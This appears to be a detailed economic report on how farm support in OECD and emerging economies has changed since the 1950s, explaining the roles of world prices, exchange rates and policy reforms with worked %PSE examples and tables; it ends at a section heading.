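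Support for British farmers has fallen since the United Kingdom left the EU. It dropped from 18–19% of their receipts in 2017–21 to 12–14% in 2022–25, according to FarmingUK's *UK farmers receive less support than EU counterparts, OECD finds* (2026). The OECD attributes some of the fall to changes in price support for beef and poultry. In the EU, price support now makes up about 28% of producer support, or about 5% of farmers' receipts.

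Support to Canadian farmers fell from 16% of their receipts in 2008–10 to 8.2% in 2022–24. In Australia and New Zealand, support was only 3% and 1% of receipts in 2008–10, so there was little left to cut.

### Rice, milk and sugar

In the 1980s, governments supported some products far more than others. Rice, milk and sugar producers got between 70% and 80% of their receipts from support policies, according to the OECD. For rice, the share was 80% in 1986, so growers received five times what their crop was worth at border prices.

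These percentages include only support for producing a particular product, such as a tariff on rice or a payment per litre of milk. They leave out payments that farmers can collect whatever they produce. So when a government replaces a guaranteed milk price with a payment per hectare, measured support for milk falls even if dairy farmers receive the same money.

Across the 54 countries in the 2025 edition, support for rice had fallen to 18% of growers' receipts by 2022–24. Policies that hold rice prices down cost growers 6% of receipts, so net support was about 12%. Support for sugar was still above 15%. Support for milk changed the most, with net support below zero in some years from 2007 onwards and in every year since 2018, so policy now costs these countries' dairy farmers more than it gives them.

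Some of this fall comes from the change in the countries covered. The earliest figures include only OECD members, while recent ones include large producers that support these products less or tax them. India, for instance, the world's largest milk producer, holds farm prices down. The old pattern has partly survived in the rich countries that used to protect these products most. In 2015–17 rice, milk and pork still made up half of Japan's price support.

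Support for cotton, by contrast, was low in the mid-1980s, rose until the 2000s, and has stayed at around 25% of receipts since. In the United States, cotton made up 2% of the value of farm production between 2002 and 2005 but received 22% of government payments.

### China, India and Argentina

In the eleven large emerging economies that the OECD covered in its 2025 edition, net producer support rose from 3.8% of gross farm receipts in 2000–02 to 6.7% in 2022–24. Positive support alone rose from about 8% to 12.2%, close to the average for OECD countries. These percentages rose even though the value of farm production grew sixfold over the same period, from USD 522 billion to USD 3.1 trillion, because support grew faster still.

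China accounts for most of the rise. Policy provided 5% of Chinese farmers' receipts in 2000–02 and 13% in 2022–24, and the OECD found no other country where the share had risen significantly. By 2023–25 the Chinese figure was 13.5%, slightly above the average for OECD countries. China's share of all positive producer support in the countries covered rose from 7% to 44%. In nominal terms, its support rose from about USD 18 billion to about USD 275 billion a year.

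China gives much of this support through prices, and its price support roughly doubled in 2012. Consumers pay for it, as they long did in rich countries. In emerging economies as a whole, farm policy had almost no net effect on consumers' spending on farm products in 2000–02, but by 2022–24 it was costing them about 4% of that spending.

India, Argentina and Viet Nam take more from their farmers than they give them. Net producer support in the three countries was between minus 11% and minus 15% of receipts in 2022–24. At minus 15%, farmers who received $100 would have received $115 at border prices without support. India also subsidises fertiliser, electricity and irrigation water, but its farmers lose more from low prices than they gain from cheap inputs.

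India's share of farmers' losses from low-price policies across the 54 countries rose from 61% in 2000–02 to 83% in 2022–24. Its farmers' losses rose from roughly USD 15 billion a year to almost USD 150 billion. Total losses vary a good deal with world prices. They reached USD 222 billion in 2022, when world food prices were very high, and fell to USD 142 billion the next year.

The all-country average combines very different policies. Chinese farmers receive high prices, Indian farmers receive low ones, and Brazil hardly intervenes in prices. Emerging economies now account for about two-thirds of farm production in the countries the OECD covers, so changes in China and India can move the average even when nothing changes in OECD member countries.

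### The upturn since 2023

Total support across 56 countries was USD 121 billion higher in 2025 than in 2023, according to the OECD. Ruíz Simón reports that it rose from 17.6% to 19.1% of the value of production, about the same share as in 2008. Support thus grew by almost 15% in two years, while the value of production grew by about 6%.

The comparison starts from a low point. In the 2025 edition, positive total support was USD 848 billion in 2022, USD 825 billion in 2023 and USD 851 billion in 2024. Unless the OECD has revised the 2024 figure substantially, about USD 100 billion of the increase came in 2025. The two countries added in the 2026 edition cannot explain much of the increase, since the 2023 total is only about USD 4 billion higher in that edition than in the 2025 one.

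Total support can also rise without farmers receiving more. It averaged USD 148 billion a year more in 2020–24 than in the decade before the pandemic, and about USD 40 billion of that increase was food subsidies for consumers.

Since 2023, farm support has increased in emerging economies mainly through policies that raise prices, and in OECD countries mainly through payments to farmers, including large amounts of one-off disaster aid.

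Producer support in OECD countries rose from USD 203 billion in 2022 to USD 234 billion in 2024, or from 12.1% to 14.0% of farm receipts. Almost all of the increase came from price support, while payments stayed at about USD 141 billion. Unusually high world prices in 2022 had narrowed the gap between domestic and border prices, so much of the later increase probably reflects a return to a more normal gap rather than more generous policy. The growth in payments must have come mostly in 2025, since in the older data they rose by only USD 2 billion between 2023 and 2024.

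Some of the new aid is small. In 2025 Spain used EUR 34 million from the European Union's farm crisis reserve and EUR 120 million from its own budget to help farmers with drought, the floods of October 2024 and costs linked to the war in Ukraine, according to *La OCDE alerta del lado oscuro de las subvenciones al campo* (Arce, 2026). It also paid farmers hit by the summer's wildfires. The OECD accepts that such aid may be necessary in exceptional cases but advises governments not to build farm policy around it.

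The United States spent far more. In December 2024 Congress approved about USD 31 billion for farmers, including about USD 10 billion to make up for low crop prices and high costs. Most of the rest was for losses from natural disasters in 2023 and 2024. A year later the government announced another USD 12 billion, nearly all of it for crop growers. All American producer support, including price support, averaged about USD 37 billion a year in 2022–24. Producer support rose from 7.0% of American farmers' receipts in 2022–24 to 8% in 2023–25. Both averages include 2023 and 2024, so the one-point rise suggests that support was about three points higher in 2025 than in 2022, although rounding and revisions make this a rough estimate.

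So far the upturn is small compared with the earlier decline. Total support was 29% of production value in 2000–02, ten points higher than in 2025, and the three-year average of producer support in OECD countries has not risen. One-off payments also end unless governments renew them, but some of the American increase will last longer. In July 2025 Congress raised the prices below which the government compensates growers of the main crops. The higher prices apply to harvests from 2025 to 2031, and the first payments under them came due in October 2026.

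## Why the percentage fell

Support can fall as a share of farmers' receipts without any government cutting it. Higher world prices or a weaker currency can narrow the gap between domestic and border prices, and farm production may grow while payments stay the same. Governments may also lower protection, but the effect on the percentage depends on how much they pay farmers in compensation. All of this happened in OECD countries after 1986, often in the same years, so reform explains only part of the fall from 35% to 13%.

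### What moves the percentage

In the wheat example, farmers grow 10 million tonnes a year. The reference price is $200 a tonne, the domestic price is $250, and the government pays farmers another $300 million, which gives a %PSE of 28.6%. Suppose a rise in the world price lifts the reference price to $240. If the government guarantees farmers $250, the gap between the two prices shrinks to $10 a tonne and price support drops from $500 million to $100 million. The %PSE halves to 14.3%, even though no law has changed and farmers still get $250 a tonne. If the government instead supports the price with a 25% tariff, the domestic price rises to $300, price support rises to $600 million and the %PSE falls only to 27.3%.

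The table adds a tariff fixed at $50 a tonne and shows what happens when the world price falls.

| Policy | %PSE at a reference price of $160 | At $200 | At $240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed price of $250 | 42.9 | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| Tariff of $50 a tonne | 33.3 | 28.6 | 25.0 |
| Tariff of 25% | 30.4 | 28.6 | 27.3 |

The percentage swings most under a guaranteed price. It swings just as much if the government lets the market set the price and pays growers the difference between that price and a target of $250. The United States made such "deficiency payments" for decades.

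The border price also depends on the exchange rate. Suppose the country's currency, the crown, is worth one dollar. If the crown loses a sixth of its value, wheat that still costs $200 abroad costs 240 crowns at the border. Measured support then falls, just as it does when the world price rises.

Growth in production lowers the percentage only if some support does not grow with it. If farmers raise output by half, to 15 million tonnes, support from the $50 tariff also rises by half, but the payments stay at $300 million and the %PSE falls to 25.9%. If the government had given all $800 million as fixed payments, the %PSE would fall to 21.1%. Inflation erodes fixed payments in the same way.

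Halving the tariff to $25 costs farmers $250 million and lowers the %PSE to 21.6%. If government payments cover half the loss, the %PSE is 25.2%, and if they cover all of it, the %PSE stays at 28.6%. A fully compensated reform therefore lowers the percentage only later, if prices and production grow and the payments do not.

### Low world prices in 1986–88

The OECD's series begins at a time of unusually low world prices. The price of American export wheat fell from about $150 a tonne in 1984 to about $113 in 1987. The dollar also fell over the same period, from about 237 yen to about 145, so the price of the wheat in yen fell by more than half. The gap between Japanese and border prices would have widened greatly even if Japan had not changed its policies.

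Anderson and colleagues found that support rates change most when world prices move sharply, citing the fall in 1986 as an example. On average, barely half of a change in the world price reaches domestic markets within a year, so when world prices fall, measured support rises. The OECD's starting point of 35% (37% in older editions) is therefore high partly because the series began when world prices were low.

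A rough calculation shows how much border prices could matter. According to the OECD's 2009 report, production in member countries in 1986–88 was worth USD 592 billion a year at the prices farmers received. Price support made up USD 185 billion of that, leaving USD 407 billion at border prices. Farmers also received USD 55 billion in payments. If border prices had been 20% higher, about enough to bring American wheat up to its average price in 1989 and 1990, the effect on the percentage would have depended on how far domestic prices rose too.

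| Rise in domestic prices | %PSE in 1986–88 | Fall to 2006–08 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 30.8 | 7.7 |
| 20% | 36.2 | 13.1 |
| Actual figures | 37.1 | 14.0 |

Almost the whole fall over the next twenty years would disappear if domestic prices had not risen at all, but the low starting prices would hardly matter if domestic prices had risen in step with border prices. Policy in the 1980s was closer to the first case. The European Community, for example, charged a levy on imported grain that rose whenever the world price fell, so that imports could not undercut its own farmers. But the 20% figure is only a guess based on wheat, and prices for meat, milk and sugar moved differently.

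### The price surges since 2007

Rising world prices also lowered measured support between 2006 and 2008. Cereal prices in mid-2008 were 150% higher than in early 2004, and rice prices were 300% higher. Support fell from 26% of receipts in 2006 to 21% in 2008. In dollars, it rose slightly, from USD 258 billion to USD 265 billion, while the value of production rose by 29%. In euros, it fell from 206 billion to 182 billion. The dollar had weakened against the euro, so whether total support rose or fell depended on the currency used.

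The OECD broke down the change in each country's support between 2007 and 2008. The table gives the change, in national currency, and how much of it came from price support and how much from payments.

| | Change in producer support (%) | From price support (points) | From payments (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −31.5 | −34.3 | 2.7 |
| Canada | −25.8 | −15.4 | −10.4 |
| Korea | −16.4 | −16.8 | 0.5 |
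| European Union | 4.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Norway | 13.8 | 10.4 | 3.4 |
| Turkey | 38.3 | 38.9 | −0.6 |
| OECD average | −2.1 | −3.5 | 1.5 |

A further breakdown showed that changes in border prices caused most of the change in price support. In Korea, a sharp rise in the price of imported rice reduced support, and a weaker won strengthened the effect. In the European Union, Japan, Norway and Switzerland, stronger currencies offset much of the rise in world prices. Turkey was the exception, where policy increased support because marketing boards raised the prices they paid farmers and bought more of the crop.

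World prices can have a large effect on the percentage. Support specifically for milk fell from more than 40% of dairy farmers' receipts in OECD countries in 2003–05 to 13% in 2006–08, mainly because world dairy prices had risen sharply.

Some governments also cut protection while prices were high and restored it afterwards. The European Union suspended import duties on most cereals in December 2007 and brought them back in October 2008. In January 2009 it resumed export subsidies for some dairy products. The OECD concluded that a substantial part of the fall in support in several countries had involved no explicit policy change, and warned that support would rise again if prices returned to their earlier trend.

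Prices dropped in late 2008, and support rose to 22% of receipts in 2009, according to WATTAgNet, a trade news site for the poultry industry. Agri Marketing's *Economic Support of Agriculture by World's Countries Falls to Record Low* reports that support fell to 18% in 2010, which the OECD called a record low and linked to high commodity prices. These figures come from different editions, so small differences between them mean little.

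The percentage then stopped falling for most of a decade. It was 18% in 2010–12, and the OECD put it at 18.2% in 2018–20. By 2022–24 it had dropped to 13.2%, after world food prices reached a record in 2022. The last two figures come from different editions, so revisions may account for some of the drop, but the editions agree closely on the earlier decades. World prices probably explain most of it, since no reform as large as those of the 1990s took place between the two periods.

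Breakdowns like the OECD's cannot fully separate policy from prices. The OECD changes one variable at a time and holds the others constant. In the wheat example with a 25% tariff, the rise in the world price takes $400 million off price support, and the rise in the domestic price adds $500 million. An analyst might attribute the $500 million to policy, although the domestic price rose only because the world price did. Liefert (2009), in *Decomposing changes in agricultural price gaps*, developed a method that accounts for how much changes in border prices affect the prices farmers receive, and applied it to Russia. Applying it to the whole OECD would require estimates of that effect for every country and product, and the estimates would change whenever a government replaced a guaranteed price with a tariff.

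### Growth in production

The OECD says the percentage fell because the value of production grew faster than support, which hardly changed in dollars. The arithmetic is correct, but much of that growth was inflation. American consumer prices rose about 2.7-fold between 1986–88 and 2022–24. If support had risen at the same rate, it would have been about USD 614 billion a year in 2022–24, and the %PSE would have been about 30%.

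The percentage fell by 22 points, mostly because the real value of support fell by almost two-thirds. Growth in production accounts for only five or six of those points. Production at border prices grew by little more than a quarter in real terms, and some of that growth came from countries for which the OECD has no data before the 1990s. These figures are approximate because they are converted to dollars, while governments paid most of the support in other currencies.

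### From high prices to payments

Nearly all of the fall in the percentage came from lower price support. The table splits the %PSE into its two parts, using the OECD's 2009 edition for the first two periods and its 2025 edition for the last. The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| | 1986–88 | 2006–08 | 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price support (% of gross farm receipts) | 28.5 | 11.3 | 4.7 |
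| Payments (% of gross farm receipts) | 8.5 | 11.9 | 8.4 |
| %PSE | 37.1 | 23.1 | 13.2 |
| Price support as a share of producer support (%) | 77 | 49 | 36 |

Price support fell by more than four-fifths as a share of receipts between the late 1980s and 2022–24. The share from payments rose and then fell back to about its late-1980s level.

The share of support that comes through prices still moves with world markets. It was about 30% in 2022, when world prices were very high, and about 40% in 2024. The OECD attributes most of the increase in its members' support since 2023 to payments, so the share probably fell again in 2025.

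The OECD also tracks a broader group of policies that it considers most likely to distort production and trade. These are price support, payments per tonne or litre, and unconditional subsidies for inputs such as fertiliser and fuel. They made up 86% of producer support in 1986–88, 74% in 1996–98, 56% in 2006–08 and about 43% (USD 95 billion a year) in 2022–24.

Governments also changed the kind of payments they made. In 1986–88, OECD countries spent USD 2 billion a year on payments that were based on past area, livestock or income and did not require farmers to produce anything. By 2006–08, they spent USD 57 billion a year on them, or 22% of all producer support. Payments based on past entitlements made up about the same share in 2020–22, according to the OECD. World prices cannot explain this change, because governments had to pass laws to create the payments.

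OECD staff said Australia, Mexico and the European Union had moved furthest from support tied to output. Korea and Japan still relied mainly on high prices in 2006–08, when Korean farmers received 2.4 times the world price on average.

### The reforms of the 1990s and 2000s

The European Union made its first large cut in guaranteed prices in 1992, under its agriculture commissioner Ray MacSharry. Over three harvests from 1993 it lowered the price public agencies paid for grain by about a third, and it cut the guaranteed price of beef by 15%. In return, cereal growers received a payment per hectare. By the third year the payment was 45 ecus (the forerunner of the euro) per tonne of their region's average past yield. A farmer in a region that had averaged six tonnes a hectare got 270 ecus a hectare, however much wheat the farm grew. Larger farms had to leave some of their land idle to qualify.

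The Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations that created the WTO, ended in 1994 with the first general limits on farm support. Between 1995 and 2000, rich countries had to:

- cut their tariffs on farm products by an average of 36%, and each tariff by at least 15%;
- cut the domestic support covered by the limits by 20% from its level in 1986–88;
- cut spending on export subsidies by 36%, and the quantity of subsidised exports by 21%, from their levels in 1986–90.

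The limits on tariffs and domestic support required less change than these numbers suggest. Governments had to convert import quotas and similar barriers into tariffs, but they could base the new tariffs on the gaps between domestic and world prices in 1986–88, when low world prices made those gaps wide. Anderson and colleagues note that many countries ended up with legal maximum tariffs well above the ones they charged, so they could still raise and lower protection as world prices changed. When Japan replaced its rice import restrictions with a tariff in 1999, it charged about 351 yen a kilogram on imports above its quota, several times the price of most foreign rice. The domestic support limits exempted the European Union's new per-hectare payments because they came with limits on production.

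The limits on export subsidies had more effect. The European Union paid most of the world's export subsidies and relied on them to dispose of its surpluses. Once it could subsidise fewer exports, it had a stronger reason to lower its internal prices, because lower prices would reduce production and let it sell more abroad without a subsidy.

In 1996, when world grain prices were high, the United States passed the Federal Agriculture Improvement and Reform Act, which ended deficiency payments for grain and cotton and let farmers choose what to plant. In their place Congress promised about $36 billion in fixed payments over seven years. The yearly amount was to fall from about $5.6 billion in 1996 to about $4 billion in 2002. Many of the law's backers saw the payments as a transition to much lower farm support.

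Grain prices then fell, and Congress approved emergency payments every year from 1998 to 2001. About $18 billion of these payments compensated farmers for low prices. An older loan programme that Congress had kept also paid out more as prices fell. Direct government payments to American farmers rose from about $7 billion in 1996 to about $23 billion in 2000. In 2002 Congress created a permanent programme that paid more when prices were low, restoring much of what it had abolished in 1996. The OECD later attributed part of the fall in American support to these programmes paying out less once prices recovered.

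In 2003 the European Union separated most of its payments from production. From 2005 its member countries began to replace payments per hectare of wheat or per head of cattle with a single payment, based in most cases on what each farm had received in 2000–02. Farmers had to follow environmental, food safety and animal welfare rules and keep their land in good condition, but they no longer had to grow anything. The reform also cut the guaranteed prices of butter by 25% and skimmed milk powder by 15%. In 2006 the European Union cut its sugar price by 36%.

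The 2003 reform greatly changed how farmers received their money but had little direct effect on the %PSE, because the OECD counts a euro of the new payment the same as a euro of the old ones.

### How far farmers were compensated

Most of the European price cuts came with payments to offset them, but the payments covered less of the loss over time. The 1992 payment was meant to cover the whole cut in the cereal price. World prices soon rose, and for a time market prices fell much less than the guaranteed price had, so many growers received compensation for losses they did not have. In late 1995 the European Union taxed wheat exports to hold down prices at home. In 1999 it cut the cereal price by another 15% and compensated growers for about half of that. Compensation for the cut in the sugar price was about 64%. Farmers with above-average yields generally recovered a smaller share of their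 losses, because cereal payments depended on regional average yields.

In the OECD as a whole, payments replaced only part of the lost price support. Between 1986–88 and 2006–08, price support fell by 17 percentage points of receipts, while payments rose by 3. In 2007 dollars, price support fell by about USD 210 billion a year and payments rose by only about USD 33 billion. Without adjusting for inflation, payments rose by more than price support fell, USD 79 billion a year against USD 57 billion, because American consumer prices rose by about 80% over those twenty years.

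These figures understate how well governments compensated farmers for actual cuts. When price support falls because the world price has risen, as in the wheat example, farmers lose nothing and need no compensation. Farmers also keep more of a fixed payment than of the same sum in price support, so a farmer could lose a dollar of price support, receive less than a dollar in payments and be no worse off. However, the PSE does not deduct what farmers spend on meeting the conditions attached to payments, and payments with conditions about how they farm rose from 4% of producer support in 1986–88 to 32% in 2006–08.

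The compensation did not keep up with inflation. Payments in OECD countries rose only from USD 134 billion a year in 2006–08 to about USD 141 billion in 2022–24, while American consumer prices rose by almost half. The real value of the payments fell by more than a quarter, and their share of farm receipts fell from 11.9% to 8.4%. Many governments thus reduced support without a new law, by not raising payments in line with prices.

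### How much of the fall came from reform

The best evidence that reform reduced support comes from the 1990s, when falling world prices should have pushed support up. In a 2011 paper, the OECD found that producer support fell by 20% in real terms between 1986 and 1999. The %PSE fell by only 2 points, because lower world prices also reduced farmers' receipts. If production had kept its real value at border prices, the same 20% cut would have lowered the percentage from 37% to 32%. Reform probably lowered the percentage by at least those five points, since it also had to offset the upward pressure on support from falling world prices.

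The choice of years can hide this. In the OECD's 2009 edition, the percentage had already fallen seven points, to 30%, by 1996–98. It must have risen most of the way back by 1999, when world prices were lower again.

Differences between countries also point to policy, since all face the same world prices in dollars. Anderson and colleagues compared support for farming with protection for other traded goods, and found that up to 2004 the European Union was the only part of the rich world where farming's advantage had shrunk significantly. There, it fell from an average of 77% in the 1980s to 11% in 2005–10. But this measure leaves out payments not tied to production, so the 2003 reform appears as a large cut even though farmers kept most of the money.

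World prices and reform both lowered the percentage after 1999, and separating their effects requires assumptions. If domestic prices would have followed border prices halfway, as in the middle row of the calculation for 1986–88, the low starting prices account for about six of the 22 points, and the surge in food prices after 2018–20 accounts for up to five more. Reform, growth in production and the erosion of payments by inflation account for the remaining 11 or so. This remainder is about four points if domestic prices would not have moved at all, and about 16 if they would have followed border prices fully.

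Reform also accounts for some of the effect of world prices. When rich countries cut their surpluses and export subsidies, they raised world prices, which narrowed the measured gaps between domestic and world prices in other countries. Biofuel mandates narrowed the gaps too, but they are a form of support that the PSE leaves out, not a reform.

Reform therefore probably explains between a quarter and a half of the fall since 1986–88, or roughly five to 11 percentage points. The higher figure applies if governments' failure to raise payments with inflation counts as reform. Different assumptions about how domestic prices respond to world prices could put the share as low as a fifth or as high as almost three-quarters.

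## Farm support before 1986

Farm support in rich countries rose for most of the three decades before the OECD began to measure it, while millions of people left farming. The OECD's series starts near the peak, so it shows the decline but not the earlier rise.

### The World Bank estimates

The best evidence on the period before 1986 comes from a World Bank research project led by the economist Kym Anderson. *Five Decades of Distortions to Agricultural Incentives* (Anderson 2009) reports estimates for 75 countries, the earliest from 1955 and the latest from 2007. Anderson and colleagues later used a version of these estimates that covers 82 countries and runs to 2010.

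The project expresses support as a nominal rate of assistance (NRA), a percentage of the value of production at border prices. Economists working on each country compared farmers' prices with border prices for about a dozen products, which made up around 70% of farm production on average. They guessed the rate for the other products, usually at less than half the rate for the measured ones, because many were fruits, vegetables and untraded staples that governments largely ignored. The project reports most direct payments, such as payments by the hectare or for past production, separately from its main series.

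The table gives average NRAs in percent. The American figures are averages of the yearly estimates in *Annual Estimates of Distortions to Agricultural Incentives in High-Income Countries* (Valenzuela, Croser and colleagues, 2008), published for the same project. The other rates are Anderson's. The number of farm workers is Anderson's figure for total support divided by the figure for support per worker, which is available from 1965.

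| | High-income countries | Western Europe | United States | Japan | Farm workers in high-income countries (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–59 | 22 | 44 | 13 | 39 | – |
| 1960–64 | 29 | 57 | 11 | 46 | – |
| 1965–69 | 35 | 68 | 11 | 50 | 38 |
| 1970–74 | 25 | 46 | 7 | 47 | 32 |
| 1975–79 | 32 | 56 | 6 | 67 | 28 |
| 1980–84 | 41 | 74 | 12 | 72 | 24 |
| 1985–89 | 53 | 82 | 17 | 119 | 21 |
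| 1990–94 | 46 | 64 | 14 | 116 | 18 |
| 1995–99 | 35 | 44 | 10 | 120 | 15 |
| 2000–04 | 32 | 37 | 16 | 120 | 13 |
| 2005–07 | 17 | 18 | 10 | 81 | 11 |

Between the late 1960s and the late 1980s, high-income countries lost 44% of their farm workers, yet the average rate of support rose by half. Over the next twenty years, the number of farm workers roughly halved again, but support fell by two-thirds, or by about half if direct payments are included.

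World food prices caused some of the sharpest changes in support rates. When prices rose steeply in 1973 and 1974, the German rate fell from 73% to 26% in two years and the Japanese rate from 59% to 19%. Both had largely recovered by 1976. In 1986 real food prices were at their lowest since 1930, which Anderson blames on an export subsidy war between Western Europe and North America. But the average rate for high-income countries had already risen from 22% to 35% by the late 1960s, so the 1986 slump explains only the last part of the rise.

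Farmers who competed with imports gained most. In high-income countries, the rate for their products rose from 31% in the late 1950s to 71% in the late 1980s, while the rate for export products rose from 4% to 22%. Governments also cut tariffs on manufactured goods over those years, so farming's advantage over other industries grew even faster than the table shows.

Some of the rise comes from changes in the data. Before 1979, the European and Japanese estimates leave out subsidies not tied to a particular product. These subsidies added 12 percentage points to the German rate in 1979, most of that year's jump from 63% to 80%. They add less to the high-income average, two or three points before the early 1980s and about five afterwards.

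The project also assumes that each product had the same rate in every member of the European Community. The French rate rises from 27% to 75% between 1961 and 1962, and the German rate from 65% to 113%. The Community's common farm policy began in 1962, but common grain prices took effect only in 1967, so the assumption probably exaggerates both increases.

The World Bank and OECD series agree closely where they overlap. The OECD's average for 1986–88 is equivalent to a nominal rate of assistance of 54%. The World Bank average, including direct payments and Europe's former communist economies, is 55% for 1985–89. Both sources give about 39% for the early 2000s. The two series are not fully independent, because the World Bank project took its figures for direct payments from the OECD.

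### Korea

Farm support changed more in Korea than in any of the countries in the table. Anderson and colleagues report Korea's figures by decade as a relative rate of assistance, which compares support for farming with protection for other traded goods. If farming had a rate of 10% and industry a rate of 25%, the relative rate would be 110 ÷ 125 − 1, or minus 12%.

| | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s |
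|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea's relative rate of assistance (%) | −13 | 42 | 126 | 180 | 148 |

In the 1960s more than half of Korean workers farmed. They received some support, about 7% in 1967, but policy protected industry more. By the 1990s farming's share of employment had fallen below a fifth and was still dropping, and support was at its highest. Taiwan followed the same course with lower levels of support, which rose from minus 4% in the 1960s to 63% in the 2000s.

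### Support now and in the 1950s

The OECD average for 2022–24 is equivalent to an NRA of 15%, about two-thirds of the rate in high-income countries in the late 1950s. The table shows the same comparison for three economies, using OECD figures for 2023–25.

| | NRA in 1955–59 (%) | %PSE in 2023–25 | %PSE converted to an NRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe (European Union in 2023–25) | 44 | 17.4 | 21 |
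| United States | 13 | 8 | 9 |
| Japan | 39 | over 35 | over 50 |

Farm support in Europe is now less than half its late-1950s level, but farming's share of jobs has fallen much further. In France, for example, about a quarter of workers farmed in the mid-1950s, and fewer than 3% do now.

Japan's nominal rate of assistance (NRA) appears to be higher now than in the 1950s, when more than a third of its workers farmed, but the OECD's estimates for Japan are higher than the World Bank's. For 1986–88 the OECD's figure converts to an NRA of 170%, while the World Bank's average is 136% even with direct payments included. If the same difference holds today, Japan's NRA is a little over 40%, close to its level in the late 1950s. Korean support is over 40% of receipts, which converts to an NRA of more than 65%, far above its level at any time in the 1960s.

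### How long support outlasted farm employment

The next table compares the declines in farm employment and farm support. The employment dates are approximate readings of national labour statistics and could be two or three years out, because the statistics differ in how they treat forestry, fishing and unpaid family workers. The support dates come from the yearly estimates of Valenzuela and colleagues, with direct payments included. Support counts as halved from the year after which it stayed at or below half its peak until the series ended in 2007.

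| | Farmers below 20% of workers | Below 10% | Below 5% | Support peaked | Support halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1940 | 1956 | 1969 | 1986 | 2006 |
| Germany (West Germany before 1990) | 1954 | 1968 | 1983 | 1983 | 2004 |
| France | 1963 | 1976 | 1994 | 1987 | 2004 |
| Japan | 1968 | 1981 | 2001 | 1994 | 2006 |

Farm support halved 25 to 50 years after farmers fell below 10% of workers. But this delay depends heavily on the employment threshold used, whether direct payments count as support, and whether a temporary fall counts as a halving.

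| Years between | United States | Germany | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers below 10% and the peak in support | 30 | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| Farmers below 10% and support halved | 50 | 36 | 28 | 25 |
| Farmers below 10% and support halved, without direct payments | 50 | 32 | 18 | 25 |
| Farmers below 10% and the first year support fell to half its peak | 39 | 21 | 13 | 25 |
| Farmers below 20% and support halved | 66 | 50 | 41 | 38 |
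| Farmers below 5% and support halved | 37 | 21 | 10 | 5 |

Counting direct payments makes the most difference in France, where they replaced much of the price support after 1992. French support had halved by 1994 if these payments are excluded, but total support first fell to half its peak in 1989, rose again, and stayed below that level only from 2004. The 2004 date is uncertain because the estimate for 2003 is only half a point above that level. Excluding 2003, the date would be 2000.

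The date of the German peak is doubtful. The estimate for beef rises from 49% in 1982 to 264% in 1983, which looks more like a change in the data than in policy. This jump accounts for about half of that year's rise in total support. Five-year averages put the German peak in the late 1960s, at 99%, compared with 91% in the early 1980s. By that measure, German support peaked at about the time farmers fell below 10% of workers, with no delay. The date by which support had halved hardly changes, because support stayed high for another two decades.

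Japan's farm support fell to half its 1994 peak in 2006, but the halving may have been temporary. Food prices were rising, and support in 1994 was well above its level in the years on either side. The OECD's figures, converted to nominal rates of assistance (NRAs), fall from 170% in 1986–88 to 96% in 2008–10 and 85% in 2015–17. By that measure, support did not halve until the mid-2010s, about 35 years after farmers fell below 10% of workers.

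In the World Bank estimates, support did not halve a fixed number of years after farm employment fell to a given level. Farmers fell below 10% of workers as early as 1956 in the United States and as late as 1981 in Japan, yet support halved in all four countries between 2004 and 2006. With a fixed delay, the halvings would also have been spread over about 25 years. High food prices in 2005–07 reduced measured support everywhere at once, which probably explains much of the clustering. France and Germany also shared one farm policy, so they are closer to one case than two.

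In Britain, farm support halved about a century after farmers fell below 10% of workers, around 1900. Support peaked in 1986 and, counting direct payments, did not halve until 2004. Once Britain joined the European Community in 1973, its farmers came under the Common Agricultural Policy, and their number had little effect on the level of support.

In Korea, support fell much sooner after farmers' share of the workforce shrank. Farmers fell below 20% of workers around 1989 and below 10% around 2002. The OECD's figure for 2008–10 converts to a nominal rate of assistance of 89%, about half the relative rate of assistance in the 1990s. The two measures differ, but support seems to have halved within about a decade of farmers falling below 10% of workers.

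New Zealand removed most of its farm support within a few years. Its support rate fell from 38% in 1983 to 15% in 1988 and 3% in 1991. Farm support can therefore be dismantled quickly, and it lasted longer elsewhere because governments kept it or replaced one form with another.

### Evidence from before 1955

Records of tariffs and trade laws go back much further, but they are better evidence of when governments protected farmers than of how much farmers gained. From the late 1100s to the 1660s, England taxed and licensed exports to keep food cheap. It then turned to protecting grain growers, and the Corn Laws of 1815 strengthened that protection. Parliament repealed them in the 1840s, when farming still employed more than a fifth of British workers. Protection returned in the 1930s, when farming employed only about 6%, and grew for the next fifty years.

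Cheap American grain reached Europe in the 1870s and 1880s, and farmers in France and Germany won tariffs against it. Between two-fifths and half of workers in both countries still farmed, so protection began long before farmers became a small minority. Danish farmers faced the same competition but moved into livestock, which they could feed on the cheap grain.

Anderson gives actual price gaps for Japanese rice, which are roughly comparable with the later NRAs. Japan put a tariff on rice in 1904, when most of its workers farmed and rice made up more than half the value of its food production. Manufacturers and merchants opposed the tariff because expensive rice pushed up wages. The domestic price was more than 30% above the import price during the First World War and more than 60% above it by the late 1930s. The World Bank project estimates support for rice at 51% in 1955, 94% in 1960 and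 645% in 1986.

Support for rice is a reasonable guide to Japanese farm support in the early twentieth century, but not in the 1980s. By 1986 rice made up only 11% of farm production at border prices, and support for all farming was 143%, including direct payments. The early figures also need care, because Japan extended protection to its colonies in Korea and Taiwan after the First World War, so Japanese growers had to compete with colonial rice protected by the same tariffs.

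European tariff rates are harder to use. Most of the evidence concerns grain, and a grain tariff raises costs for farmers who buy feed, so its rate overstates support for farming as a whole. Governments often set tariffs as a fixed sum per tonne, so the percentage rate rose whenever prices fell. In the 1930s they added quotas and import bans, whose effects a tariff rate does not capture. Comparing an average tariff of 30% in 1900 or 1935 with an NRA of 30% in 1955 therefore requires farm-gate and border prices for the main products.

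## Support per farmer and relative to farming's economic weight

The percentage PSE (%PSE) measures support as a share of farmers' receipts. Dividing the same support by the number of farm workers, or by the size of the economy, can give a different trend. If half of a country's farm workers leave and the rest use bigger machines to produce as much as before, support per worker doubles while the %PSE stays the same. If other industries grow and farming does not, support becomes a smaller share of national income even though farmers receive the same amount.

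### Four ways to measure support

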